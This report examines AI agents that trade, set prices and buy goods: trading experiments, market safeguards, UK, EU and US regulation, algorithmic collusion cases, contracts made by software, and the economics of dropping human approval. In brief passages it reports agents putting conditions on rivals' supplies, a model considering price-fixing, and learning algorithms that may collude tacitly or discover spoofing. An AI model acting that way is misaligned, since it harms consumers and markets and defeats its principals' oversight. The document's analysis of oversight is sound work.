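Naja and colleagues' study is the longest of the trading experiments, at six and a half months. The researchers all work for Hygentra AI, which sells trading agents. They examined 2,627 closed positions, mostly in cryptocurrencies, that four of the company's agents took between February and August 2026. Of these, 2,144 were simulated against live prices. The other 483, all from 21 July on, involved real orders on the trading platform Hyperliquid.

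The agents had limited freedom. People wrote each agent's strategy and risk rules, including a maximum of five open positions. The language model chose what to trade, whether to bet on a rise or a fall in price, and where to set the stop, the price at which a losing trade would be closed. Conventional software carried out the orders. Naja and colleagues say the paper makes no "claim of unsupervised autonomy".

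One paper reports that 97.5% of the total loss on losing trades fell within the stops that the agents had declared. For example, a trade with a 1% stop that loses 1.2% has a sixth of its loss outside the limit. The execution software enforced the stops, so this result mostly measures how well that software worked, although the paper presents it as evidence of discipline. The figure is weak evidence of what a language model would do if it had to close its own losing trades.

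One of 24 runs exceeded the limit of five positions for 28 days. From 13 to 25 August, a deliberate configuration change during a move to new infrastructure left the software unable to execute stop-loss or take-profit orders. Real orders had started three weeks earlier, and the period included the sharpest price rise in the sample. People had switched off this control while the agents still had positions open, so the failure was closer to Knight Capital's than to the scenarios about scheming AI.

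The profits were too small to support firm conclusions. The average trade made 0.05% after an assumed cost of 0.09% to open and close it, so a cost of 0.15% would have turned the average into a loss. The records also omit the size of about 89% of the positions, so nobody can calculate from them how much an account would have gained or lost. Removing 30 trades from the August outage leaves two agents in profit and two in loss.

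### Small stakes and short lives

The experiments with real money tended to involve small sums, limited powers or both.

| Experiment | Money | What agents did without approval | Length | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Real | Set prices, gave discounts, chose stock | A month | Supplied and restocked the shop |
| Project Vend, phase two | Real | Set prices and made sales | Several months | Handled purchases, stopped bad plans |
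| GPT-4 pricing | Simulated | Set every price | 300 rounds | Wrote the instructions |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Simulated | Ran the whole business | A simulated year | Wrote the instructions |
| Magentic Marketplace | Simulated | Searched, negotiated and paid | One request per customer | Designed the market |
| Project Deal | Real, about $4,000 in all | Negotiated and closed sales | A short pilot | Stated their wishes, exchanged the goods |
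| Alpha Arena | Real, $10,000 per model | Opened and closed trades | About two and a half weeks | Set the rules |
| Federal Reserve herding test | Simulated | Chose whether to trade | Short repeated games | Supplied the information |
| Hygentra's agents | 18% of positions used real orders | Chose trades within set strategies | Six and a half months | Wrote the rules, disabled the stops, repaired records |

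Small stakes can make agents look either less or more reliable than they would be in a real firm. An office shop has no compliance department, whereas a real firm's might catch a promise to sell onions in January before an agent made it. But people also have little to gain from cheating an office shop, and in most of these tests no opponent was paid to find the agents' weaknesses. None of the agents held enough money to cause a large spillover.

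The results also go out of date quickly. Most of the models in the Microsoft study were at least a generation old by the summer of 2026, and newer ones may compare offers more patiently. Fixing one weakness won't necessarily fix the others. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, Claude went from giving away metal cubes to putting conditions on its rivals' supplies, which is the opposite mistake from a customer's point of view. A deployer that had set only a minimum price, to stop the agent selling at a loss, would have had no limit to prevent the later behaviour.

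A supplier can replace the model a firm rents even if the firm didn't choose the change. If this happens in June, a test from March was run on a different agent, even though the instructions, tools and spending limits are the same. Rerunning the test is cheap compared with the contracts a purchasing agent might sign, but the firm has to know that the model has changed.

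## What the law requires of firms whose software trades, prices or buys

Courts and regulators generally treat software as a tool of the firm that uses it, so the firm has to honour the contracts its software makes and is responsible when its software breaks rules. This applies even if the firm rents a model and doesn't know that the supplier has replaced it. The approach works well when one firm makes a mistake and somebody can trace the loss back to it, but badly when many firms each act lawfully and together cause harm because their systems all sell the same shares or match the same prices.

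### One order and the checks it meets

Suppose a US investment fund lets an AI agent trade for it. The agent plans to sell 20,000 shares at $50 each, worth $1 million, but mistakenly enters an order for 2 million shares, worth $100 million. The order goes first to the fund's broker, because only registered brokers and dealers can be members of a US stock exchange.

At the broker, the order is subject to Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010. The broker must block any order that would take the customer past a preset credit limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. If the fund's limit is $30 million, the broker's software rejects the order before anyone has noticed the error. The broker must also keep these checks under its direct and exclusive control, so the fund's agent can't loosen them. There is a narrow exception for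 customers that are brokers themselves.

Now suppose the agent splits the sale into 100 orders of 20,000 shares. Each order is the size the fund intended, and a check on single orders would pass them all. But the credit limit must apply to the customer's combined orders, so the 31st order is blocked. Citigroup's London desk had no such check on combined orders in 2022.

The SEC left the size of the limits to brokers, and some set them so high that they stopped nothing. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million to settle an SEC case about at least 15 market disruptions that its orders caused. In a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, one of its limits allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, or about 63 days of trading. Brokers must review their controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them, but a reviewer who checks only that a limit exists would not notice that it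 is too high.

European law is more detailed about what happens inside the trading firm. RTS 6, the EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, took effect in January 2018, and Britain copied it into its own law when it left the EU. The standard covers trading in which a computer determines details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. This includes trading by a language-model agent as well as by a fixed program from 2005.

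Before using a new algorithm, or substantially changing an old one, the firm must test that it doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. It must run these tests away from the live market. When the algorithm goes live, the firm must at first set limits on its activity, such as the number of securities it trades and the size of its positions. Once a year, the firm assesses its algorithms and controls in a report that senior management approves, and it checks that its systems could cope with twice the heaviest traffic of the previous six months. If a supplier replaces the underlying model partway through the year, the firm may have to test again before the annual review.

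Trading software must block orders with extreme prices, values or volumes. The firm must also count how often a strategy repeats. After a set number of repetitions, the system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A trader who wants to send a blocked order needs the risk department to check it and a designated person to authorise it.

People must also watch the trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds. At the rate Knight Capital's unwanted positions grew in 2012, five seconds would have added about $12.5 million to them, far less than the total it ended up with. Finally, RTS 6 requires a kill switch that can cancel all the firm's outstanding orders at every trading venue. The switch need not be automatic, so somebody usually has to decide to use it.

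The US market access rule doesn't explicitly require a kill switch. In 2015 the US futures regulator proposed detailed controls for firms that trade by algorithm, including a way to cancel their orders immediately. It withdrew the plan in 2020 and adopted general principles for exchanges instead.

### Halts at the exchange

If the fund's mistaken order passes the broker's checks, the exchange may still stop the damage. Since 2013, US exchanges have prevented trades outside a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies, the band is 5% either way for most of the day. If the share the fund is trading has averaged $50, nobody can trade it below $47.50. If sellers offer it at that price and buyers don't buy all the shares offered within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

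Because the band moves with the price, it stops a sudden fall but may not stop a gradual one. A share that fell steadily by 3% every five minutes would stay inside its band and lose about 31% in an hour.

A separate set of circuit breakers covers the whole US stock market. Trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless either happens after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Exchanges halted trading under these rules four times in March 2020. On 6 May 2010 the index was down more than 8% at its worst, enough to trigger the first halt under today's rules but not under the looser rules then in force.

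Neither the EU nor Britain has a market-wide trading halt. Each venue sets its own halts for individual shares. In the EU, an important venue that stops trading in a share must be able to notify supervisors, who then decide whether other venues should stop too.

| Control | Who must have it | Does it work without a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, price and size limits | US brokers; EU and British trading firms | Yes, though people choose the limits and may authorise exceptions |
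| Switch-off after repeated executions | EU and British trading firms | Yes, but a person must turn the system back on |
| Real-time monitoring | EU and British trading firms | The alerts do, but a person has to act on them |
| Kill switch | EU and British trading firms | Usually not |
| Price bands and market-wide halts | US stock exchanges | Yes |
| Testing and annual review | EU and British trading firms; US brokers review their controls | No |

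The automatic controls measure prices and quantities, not the reasons for a trade, so they work as well on a language model as on a fixed program. They also do not stop a harmful strategy made up of modest trades at normal prices.

Under US law, for example, a trader commits spoofing by placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. In the first criminal conviction for spoofing, of the trader Michael Coscia in 2015, prosecutors relied partly on his programmer's testimony that Coscia had wanted software that worked like a decoy. If a learning algorithm discovered the tactic, as in FMSB's hypothetical case, there might be no such witness and no person who had the intent. A regulator could still accuse the firm of failing to supervise its software. A case is easier to make under EU and British law, which prohibit orders that are likely to give a misleading signal and don't generally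 require proof of intent.

### Who answers for an AI agent in finance

In Britain, regulators can hold a named manager responsible as well as the firm. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their defined area of responsibility. In its guidance of 24 November 2026, the FCA applied this duty to AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, managers must take reasonable steps to understand the risks, oversee the systems and make sure problems reach someone who can deal with them. The firm has to show that it can manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations", so an annual test is not enough.

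An older case gives some idea of what reasonable steps involve. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system run by a sister company, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank got enough assurance that the supplier was ready. Most of the British firms in the 2026 survey relied mainly on their AI suppliers' own assurances, so many managers may be in a similar position.

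The guidance also covers customers' own agents. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, a firm should work out how it will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities doing so would create. This leaves much to each bank's judgement, and banks may reach different answers, as they have in the United States. Breeden listed liability for mistaken or fraudulent agent payments among the biggest questions regulators and industry still had to settle. The British Treasury was then planning to consult on how payment rules should adapt.

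Technology companies can come under the same rules. The FCA warned that calling a business a technology provider doesn't exempt it if its product gives financial advice or provides payment services. CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* notes that the warning coincided with the British launch of Meta's Muse, a personal agent that Meta says can renew car insurance and make purchases. The FCA didn't name any company. A product can become a regulated service after launch if the supplier adds new abilities, so the FCA plans to keep assessing such products as they change.

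Financial regulation does not cover tools that give general information without a recommendation tailored to the user. According to Legal 500, Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told members of Parliament in October 2026 that this boundary may eventually need to move. Unregulated tools could still lead many people to act alike. For example, a chatbot that gave a million savers the same general opinion about a bank could set off withdrawals without giving anyone regulated advice.

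The FCA relies on existing law and says on its website that it does not plan extra regulations for AI. An official inquiry, the Mills Review, supported that approach in July 2026 and found the framework sound. According to Slaughter and May's *what the mills review says about ai in financial services* (2026), the review also set out five levels of autonomy, with people moving from doing tasks themselves to setting boundaries and granting permissions. A duty to take reasonable steps can apply at every level, but as autonomy increases it becomes harder to say what a manager should have done about a decision no person made.

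In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). It asked for comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. The FCA's guidance on agents came out before that deadline, as did a set of examples of good and poor practice in October.

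Those examples suggest some firms weren't meeting the existing duties. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was accountable for them, and that staff had no clear way to raise risks as they emerged. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that some firms didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

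The FCA will also extend its incident-reporting rules to significant AI failures and near-misses. Of its recent measures, this one may help the market as a whole the most. Each firm sees only its own faults, but a regulator that receives reports of the same small fault from several firms can act before it causes a large loss at another.

### When an agent must ask

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published final guidance on AI on 15 October 2026. The FSB has no power to bind firms, but national regulators often build on its work. Four of the guidance's 12 practices concern governance across the whole company, and the other eight cover an AI system from its first assessment to its retirement, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

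The FSB strengthened its advice on agents after consulting on a draft in June. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and supervise higher-risk uses more intensively. According to the Greek technology site Infocom, the level of oversight should depend on factors including how important and risky the use is, how autonomous and complex the system is, and how well people can explain what it does.

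Choosing a trigger for approval is difficult because an agent can split a purchase into contracts that each fall below it, as the kettle buyer's agent could. A trigger of £20,000 in total monthly spending would have caught the second of its three contracts.

The FSB also deleted a line that told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". The final version warns that agents don't reason as people do and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This is a sensible change. A manager who tells an employee to reduce the firm's borrowing by Friday doesn't need to add that selling everything at half price is unacceptable, but may need to tell an agent. An agent's abilities can also change when someone gives it a new tool or prompt, so its approval rules may need to change too.

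The FSB's triggers are compatible with Breeden's doubt that a person can approve every action. If an agent performs 10,000 actions a day and 1% of them need approval, careful reviews of five minutes each take eight hours and 20 minutes, about one person's working day. If 10% need approval, the firm needs ten reviewers or much quicker reviews, and quick reviewers tend to accept whatever the software suggests.

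### A market-wide stop for AI trading

None of these duties requires a firm to know what other firms' systems will do. RTS 6 requires a firm to test its own algorithm, which could pass every test even if 40 competitors had built systems that would sell on the same signal.

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need a control, similar to a circuit breaker or a kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a subject for research, along with building public policy aims into agents' objectives. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations that test which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

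A trading halt that applied to everyone would be much like the US market-wide halt, but one for AI alone would be new, and somebody would have to identify which orders to block. EU rules already require firms to record which algorithm made an investment decision, but that label doesn't show whether the algorithm uses AI or shares a model with competitors. An order from a person who clicks "sell" on a chatbot's advice would have no such label.

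The stop would also block buyers. If half of the willing buyers use AI, removing every AI system from a falling market could leave human sellers with half as many buyers. The firms' own automatic pauses also removed buyers in 2010. Some firms would be halfway through a pair of trades. A dealer that had just bought £100 million of shares and was about to sell futures against them would lose £5 million if prices fell another 5% while its system was off.

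Traders may also sell sooner if they expect a halt. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading in shares after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on the rule's first day. Three days later it closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that night. The thresholds were close together, which probably made the rush to sell worse. Software that could estimate the chance of a halt could sell early for the same reason, and faster than people can.

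Regulators could instead focus on the suppliers that many firms share. A 2023 law lets the British Treasury designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The financial regulators can then set resilience rules for that company directly. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said the regime may help as firms come to depend on AI providers, but would "only partially address some risks relating to frontier AI". It said the authorities would keep assessing those risks.

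The regime probably has two gaps, though the published record doesn't list them. First, it is mainly about whether a supplier's services keep running, so it may not cover a model that stays available but gives 50 fund managers the same bad advice. Second, firms can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. If 50 firms did this with the same model, they would all be exposed to its faults, but there would be no ongoing provider to regulate.

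The EU has a similar regime. Its first list of critical technology providers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, mostly in cloud, data and IT services. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, but financial firms use many AI models through cloud companies that were.

### Why matching a rival's price is usually legal

Competition law has an even larger gap for collective behaviour, which courts left on purpose. The US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination that still requires some contact between firms. Two petrol stations can normally read each other's signs and keep their prices high without breaking the law, as long as they have no contact. In 1993 the US Supreme Court described such tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

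The reason is that courts lack a practical remedy, as the legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962. A court could order such firms to ignore their rivals' likely reactions, which no sensible seller can do, or it could set the price itself. To order the two stations to charge €1.55 instead of €1.60, a judge would need to know their costs and issue a new order each time the price of oil changed. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, replied in 1969 that sellers choose to coordinate in this way and that the law could punish the choice, but courts mostly followed Turner.

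Software weakens Turner's argument, because a court can't order a manager to stop thinking about competitors but can order a firm to delete a line of code. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit pricing algorithms with particular properties, such as rewarding and punishing rivals' prices. Investigators could test for these properties by running a suspect program against simulated competitors. This would be difficult, because researchers with full access to simulated Q-learning programs still disagree about whether those programs punish each other.

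The law is much clearer when people agree first and use software to carry out the agreement, because that is an ordinary conspiracy. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers, who had programmed their repricing tools to follow the agreement. The following year Britain's competition authority fined the poster seller Trod £163,371 for a similar arrangement with a competitor.

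A message sent through a shared platform can be enough to implicate firms in collusion. Eturas, which ran a Lithuanian travel-booking system, told the agencies using it that it was capping their online discounts at 3%. In 2016 the EU's highest court held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in the collusion unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting or reporting it. Proving that an agency had read the message required evidence beyond the fact that it was sent.

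The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, in use since July 2023, apply the same thinking to pricing algorithms. The Commission compares an algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's direction, so a firm can't escape liability by arguing that software chose its prices. The FSB dropped nearly the same comparison because it was a poor guide to how agents behave, but it still works as a rule for deciding who is liable. The guidelines don't make independent price matching illegal, and EU courts have held since the 1970s that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do.

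### RealPage and the new American laws

The RealPage case falls between an explicit agreement and independent matching. The Justice Department alleged that competing landlords gave private data to one company, knowing that its software would use the data to recommend rents to all of them. It didn't accuse the landlords of meeting to set rents.

The settlement with RealPage proposed in November 2025 deals mainly with data. RealPage may not use competitors' private information when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on such information only if it is at least a year old, and those models may not estimate effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. Like other federal antitrust settlements, the settlement becomes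 a binding judgment only when a court approves it.

These terms should make it harder for the software to learn how tenants move between buildings in one neighbourhood, which a landlord coordinating with others would want to know. They don't prohibit software that learns from public listings how to keep rents high.

Tenants also sued, and in October 2025, 26 landlords and property managers agreed to pay more than $141 million to settle a class action, again without admitting wrongdoing. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated the extra markup at about $1.5 billion a year, so the payment equals roughly five weeks of it. The comparison is rough because the estimate covers many landlords outside the settlement.

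Antitrust claims over shared pricing software are much weaker when the software doesn't pool competitors' private data. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against customers of Las Vegas hotels that had bought the same pricing software from Cendyn. The court held that buying the same product as a competitor doesn't in itself restrain trade. By then the customers no longer claimed that the hotels had agreed with one another, and they didn't claim that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with the others.

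California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers more than rents. It applies to any "common pricing algorithm", meaning any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The data need not be private. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy. It also forbids coercing someone to adopt the recommended price, even without proof of a conspiracy. Lawsuits are also easier to start, because the complaint no longer has to contain facts that tend to rule out independent action.

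New York's law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, is stricter but applies only to housing. A landlord breaks it by knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that collects and analyses data from several landlords and recommends rents or occupancy levels. Nobody has to prove that the landlords spoke to each other or that anyone coerced them. RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech.

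Both states' laws apply only when competitors use the same software. Neither would cover two shops that wrote their own programs and ended up with high prices because one could react faster than the other. Evidence from online retailers suggests that software may commonly raise prices this way.

The FTC's power to ban "unfair methods of competition" is probably the best way to challenge one firm's pricing strategy under US law, since it doesn't require an agreement between firms. The FTC is using this power against Amazon over Project Nessie. A judge allowed the claim to proceed in 2024 and later scheduled the trial for February 2027. The FTC lost an important case of this kind in 1984, when an appeals court held that the agency needed some sign of oppressive behaviour, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent business reason. The FTC may have that evidence if its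 account of why Amazon built Nessie is right. Such evidence would be much harder to find if a firm used a learning algorithm and had only told it to seek profit.

### Contracts that nobody read

The law on automated purchasing is simpler. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, allows two computer programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. New York has its own statute, and federal law also recognises contracts made by software when the software's actions are legally attributable to the firm. The 1999 act's drafters foresaw that programs would one day act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the act accordingly.

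The act lets a person who types 100 instead of 10 while dealing with a company's program cancel the order, if the program gave no chance to correct the mistake and the person acts promptly. It gives no such right to a company whose software agent makes the same mistake. The company has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which usually gives less protection.

English law reaches much the same result without a special statute. The Law Commission concluded in 2021 that existing contract law could deal with agreements made by code. English courts judge an agreement by what a reasonable person on the other side would have understood. The invented retailer would therefore probably have to pay for all three kettle contracts. Its rule that a buyer must sign above £20,000 is internal, and a supplier could hardly be expected to enforce a rule it had never heard of.

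The law is less certain about an order that is plainly odd. Suppose the agent orders 50,000 kettles instead of 5,000, at a cost of £550,000, from a supplier that has only ever sold the retailer 100 at a time. Under the 2024 model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade-law commission, a system's actions count by default as those of the person who uses it. But the supplier can't rely on the order if the retailer couldn't reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the retailer didn't expect it. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

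In the leading case, *Quoine v B2C2*, the court upheld the surprising contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017 a fault left its order book without normal prices, and its software began to close customers' positions. The trading firm B2C2 had programmed its system to offer the currency ether at an extreme price if the market ran short of orders. The two systems traded at about 250 times the going rate, and B2C2 received around 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

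Singapore's highest court ruled for B2C2 in 2020, by four judges to one. The majority judged whether B2C2 had taken advantage of a mistake by what its programmer knew and intended when he wrote the software. He had chosen the extreme price as a precaution and did not know that Quoine's system would fail. Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on seeing the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious.

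The majority's test suits programs that do exactly what someone wrote, as the court said the software in the case did. It would be awkward to apply to a language-model agent. Nobody chose the price in advance, and the person who wrote "buy kettles for no more than £11" had no view about any particular supplier's mistake. If the agent had recorded in its notes that the supplier had probably misplaced a decimal point, a court would have to decide whether the firm knew what its agent had written, a problem that Lord Mance's approach avoids.

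Firms have had little success in blaming their software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The passenger won because the airline had carelessly misled him, not because it had breached a contract, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Still, it would be surprising if a higher court let a company avoid responsibility for information on its own website.

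These rules give a firm a strong reason to limit what its purchasing agent can sign. They protect only the firm's trading partners. If Amazon's software wrongly stops ordering from a small manufacturer, the manufacturer usually has no claim, because no contract obliged Amazon to keep buying.

### What firms have paid for

Fines in trading cases vary widely relative to the firms' losses. Knight's $12 million fine added less than 3% to its losses, so it can have done little to change the incentives of a firm like Knight. Citigroup's two British fines totaled £61.7 million, well above its $48 million loss on the trade. A fine that large gives a firm a reason to spend more on controls than its own losses would justify, as a fine for harm to others should.

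Regulators found these cases fairly easy to prove because the accidents were public and the missing controls were documented. But enforcement was slow. The Citigroup fines took two years, and the SEC settled its case against Merrill Lynch in 2016, over disruptions that ran from late 2012 to mid-2014. In that time, the supplier of an AI agent might have replaced the agent's model several times.

No competition authority appears to have won a case in which learning algorithms raised prices without people agreeing, pooling data or planning the strategy. That may mean it seldom happens, but authorities would also rarely investigate without a written record, such as an email, of people discussing it.

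Correlated selling is even less suited to punishment afterwards. Suppose 40 funds each sell £500 million of bonds on the same afternoon, £20 billion in all, and the market stops functioning. Each fund tested its software, kept within its limits and sold for a sensible reason. A regulator could not identify which fund's sales did the damage, and no fund would have broken a rule by selling.

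## Why firms keep or give up control

Firms have little legal reason to prevent losses that nobody can trace to them, so they decide for themselves how much control is worth paying for. They still have good reason to keep some control, because faulty software usually loses its owner's money. That reason is weaker when other people would bear most of the loss, or when competitors that check less can act sooner.

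### The price of approval

Dropping human approval saves a firm time and salaries. Let G be what it gains each year by doing so, and p the resulting increase in the yearly chance of a serious failure. Let L be the firm's own loss from such a failure, and X the spillover onto everyone else. A firm that cares only about its average profit drops approval if

G > pL

For the economy as a whole, dropping it is worthwhile only if

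G > p(L + X)

A hypothetical securities dealer spends £3 million a year on reviewers and loses another £5 million in trades missed while waiting for their approval, so G, its gain from dropping approval, is £8 million a year. Dropping approval also raises the annual chance of a serious failure by 2 percentage points. A failure would cost the dealer £200 million and other people £600 million. The dealer's own expected loss is £4 million a year, so it drops approval and expects to be £4 million better off. The total expected loss, including other people's, is £16 million, twice the dealer's £8 million gain.

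With these numbers, the dealer would keep approval only if p were above 4%, while the economy is better off with approval whenever p is above 1%. Even the 1% threshold is too high, because a rival would take some of the £5 million in trades the dealer misses. If a rival took all of them, dropping approval would save the economy only the £3 million in salaries, and the threshold would fall below 0.4%.

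Suppose the dealer then adds a position limit, which cuts its own loss from a failure to £50 million but other people's only to £400 million. The total expected loss without approval falls from £16 million to £9 million, which is still more than the gain. But the dealer's own share falls from £4 million to £1 million, so it has even less reason to pay for approval.

Firms also have to guess p, and they can learn little about it from experience when failures are rare. If p is 2% and there is no other risk, the chance of ten years without a failure is about 82%. Most managers who dropped approval would therefore seem right for a decade, while any who kept it would seem to have wasted £80 million.

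### Capital and liability

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they have put into the firm. If the dealer has £100 million of capital and loses £200 million, its owners lose £100 million and its lenders and trading partners bear the rest. The owners' expected loss is then £2 million a year instead of £4 million. Making the dealer also pay for the spillover would not raise the owners' expected loss, because the dealer has no money left to pay with. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof" problem.

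| Dealer's capital | Losses it must pay for | Most the owners can lose | Owners' expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | Its own | £100 million | £2 million |
| £100 million | Everyone's | £100 million | £2 million |
| £800 million | Its own | £200 million | £4 million |
| £800 million | Everyone's | £800 million | £16 million |

The dealer keeps approval only in the last case. To do so, it must stand to lose more than £400 million, which requires both the capital and a duty to compensate other people. With a riskier system, more capital alone could be enough. If p were 5%, raising the dealer's capital from £100 million to £200 million would raise the owners' expected loss from £5 million to £10 million, and they would keep approval to protect themselves.

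International bank rules require banks to hold capital against operational losses, including those from faulty systems, but the standard formula depends mainly on a bank's income. Britain and the EU chose to leave past losses out of it. So a bank that stopped requiring approval for its software's trades wouldn't automatically need more capital, although its supervisor could demand more.

A regulator could instead require extra capital for any system that acts without approval. The regulator would have to estimate p and X to set the amount, and would probably get both wrong. But requiring no extra capital is right only if the spillover is close to zero.

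### Careless firms and fast firms

Firms lose out to competitors when their software loses money. Knight Capital lost its independence within a year because of its runaway orders, and some of the money it lost went to competitors with working controls. This pressure works without a regulator, but it can be slow.

Suppose 100 careful trading firms and 100 careless ones each start with £100 million. The careful firms earn 8% a year. The careless ones earn 12%, but each has a 5% chance every year of losing everything. After ten years, about 60 of the careless firms are left, with £311 million each, while every careful firm has £216 million. As a group, the careless firms have done worse, with about £19 billion against £22 billion. But the 60 or so largest firms are all careless, and a newcomer deciding whose methods to copy would probably pick one of them.

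Competition can also push careful firms to drop approval. Imagine two dealers competing for £20 million of profit a year. If they work at the same speed, they split it equally. If only one drops approval, it reaches the best trades sooner and takes £16 million. Dropping approval also costs a dealer £3 million a year in expected losses, after subtracting the salaries it saves. Their yearly profits, with dealer A's first, are:

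| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | £10 million, £10 million | £4 million, £13 million |
| **A drops approval** | £13 million, £4 million | £7 million, £7 million |

Firms A and B each earn £3 million more by dropping approval, whatever the other does. So both drop it and earn £7 million each, when they could have earned £10 million each by both keeping it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. These payoffs don't include the spillover.

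Both of these dealers would welcome a rule that made everyone keep approval, unlike the dealer that profited from dropping it. The expected penalty for breaking the rule would have to exceed £3 million, so if the regulator caught one offender in ten, the fine would have to exceed £30 million. The rule would also have to cover any foreign competitor able to take the same trades.

Slower markets would help firms keep control by making speed less valuable. The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges collect orders and match them in batches, for example every tenth of a second. That would remove the advantage of being a millisecond faster, but a person who took 30 seconds to approve an order would still miss 300 auctions. Hourly auctions would leave time for approval, but everyone would have to wait up to an hour to trade.

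Customers could also resolve the dilemma by paying for reliability. If they gave any dealer that kept approval an extra £4 million of profit a year, keeping it would be the better choice whatever the other dealer did. But customers would need a way to check which dealers had kept it, and firms that trade only their own money have no customers to reward them.

Without a rule, the dealers would find it hard to keep approval in place, because a dealer can't see whether a person approved its rival's order. In principle, each could be ready to drop approval if the other did, which is how two petrol stations can keep prices high, but the stations can do this because they see each other's prices.

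All this assumes that dropping approval makes a firm better at trading. In very fast trading it clearly does, and firms there have long relied on automatic limits. For more autonomous strategies, the evidence is weaker. In 2025, the Bank of England's contacts had not found that newer models reliably beat their existing ones, so the advantage worth £6 million in the example may be close to zero, and firms can keep approval without losing much money. If newer models start to beat existing ones reliably, the kind of pressure behind the gradual-loss argument could lead the same managers to drop approval, even if they are no more reckless than before.

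### Telling software what to want

Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. When the agent is an employee, the principal worries about laziness and self-interest, and can respond with bonuses, audits and the threat of dismissal. When the agent is software, which isn't lazy and doesn't respond to bonuses, the harder problem is specifying what the principal wants.

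*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares an AI system's objective to a contract that can't cover every situation. Contracts between people have the same gaps, but law, custom and common sense fill many of them. An employee told to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that nobody mentioned, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock it over. The paper proposes research into AI that can work out such implied terms for itself.

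Language models are probably much better at recognizing implied terms than the systems of 2019, because they learned from text full of human customs. But an agent can know an implied term and still consider breaking it, as Fable 5 did with price-fixing.

In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe two ways an agent can fail to learn what its principal wants. The principal may be unable to state it fully, or the agent may misread what the principal did state. Both problems get worse when the principal cares about more things. Someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer also cares about schools, noise, commuting and the layout. They therefore expect people to adopt agents sooner where preferences are simple.

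By that reasoning, firms should delegate trading sooner than complicated purchasing, because a trading objective can be as short as return divided by volatility. But such an objective is easy to write partly because it omits effects on other people, so a trading agent could do exactly what its owner intends and still harm others.

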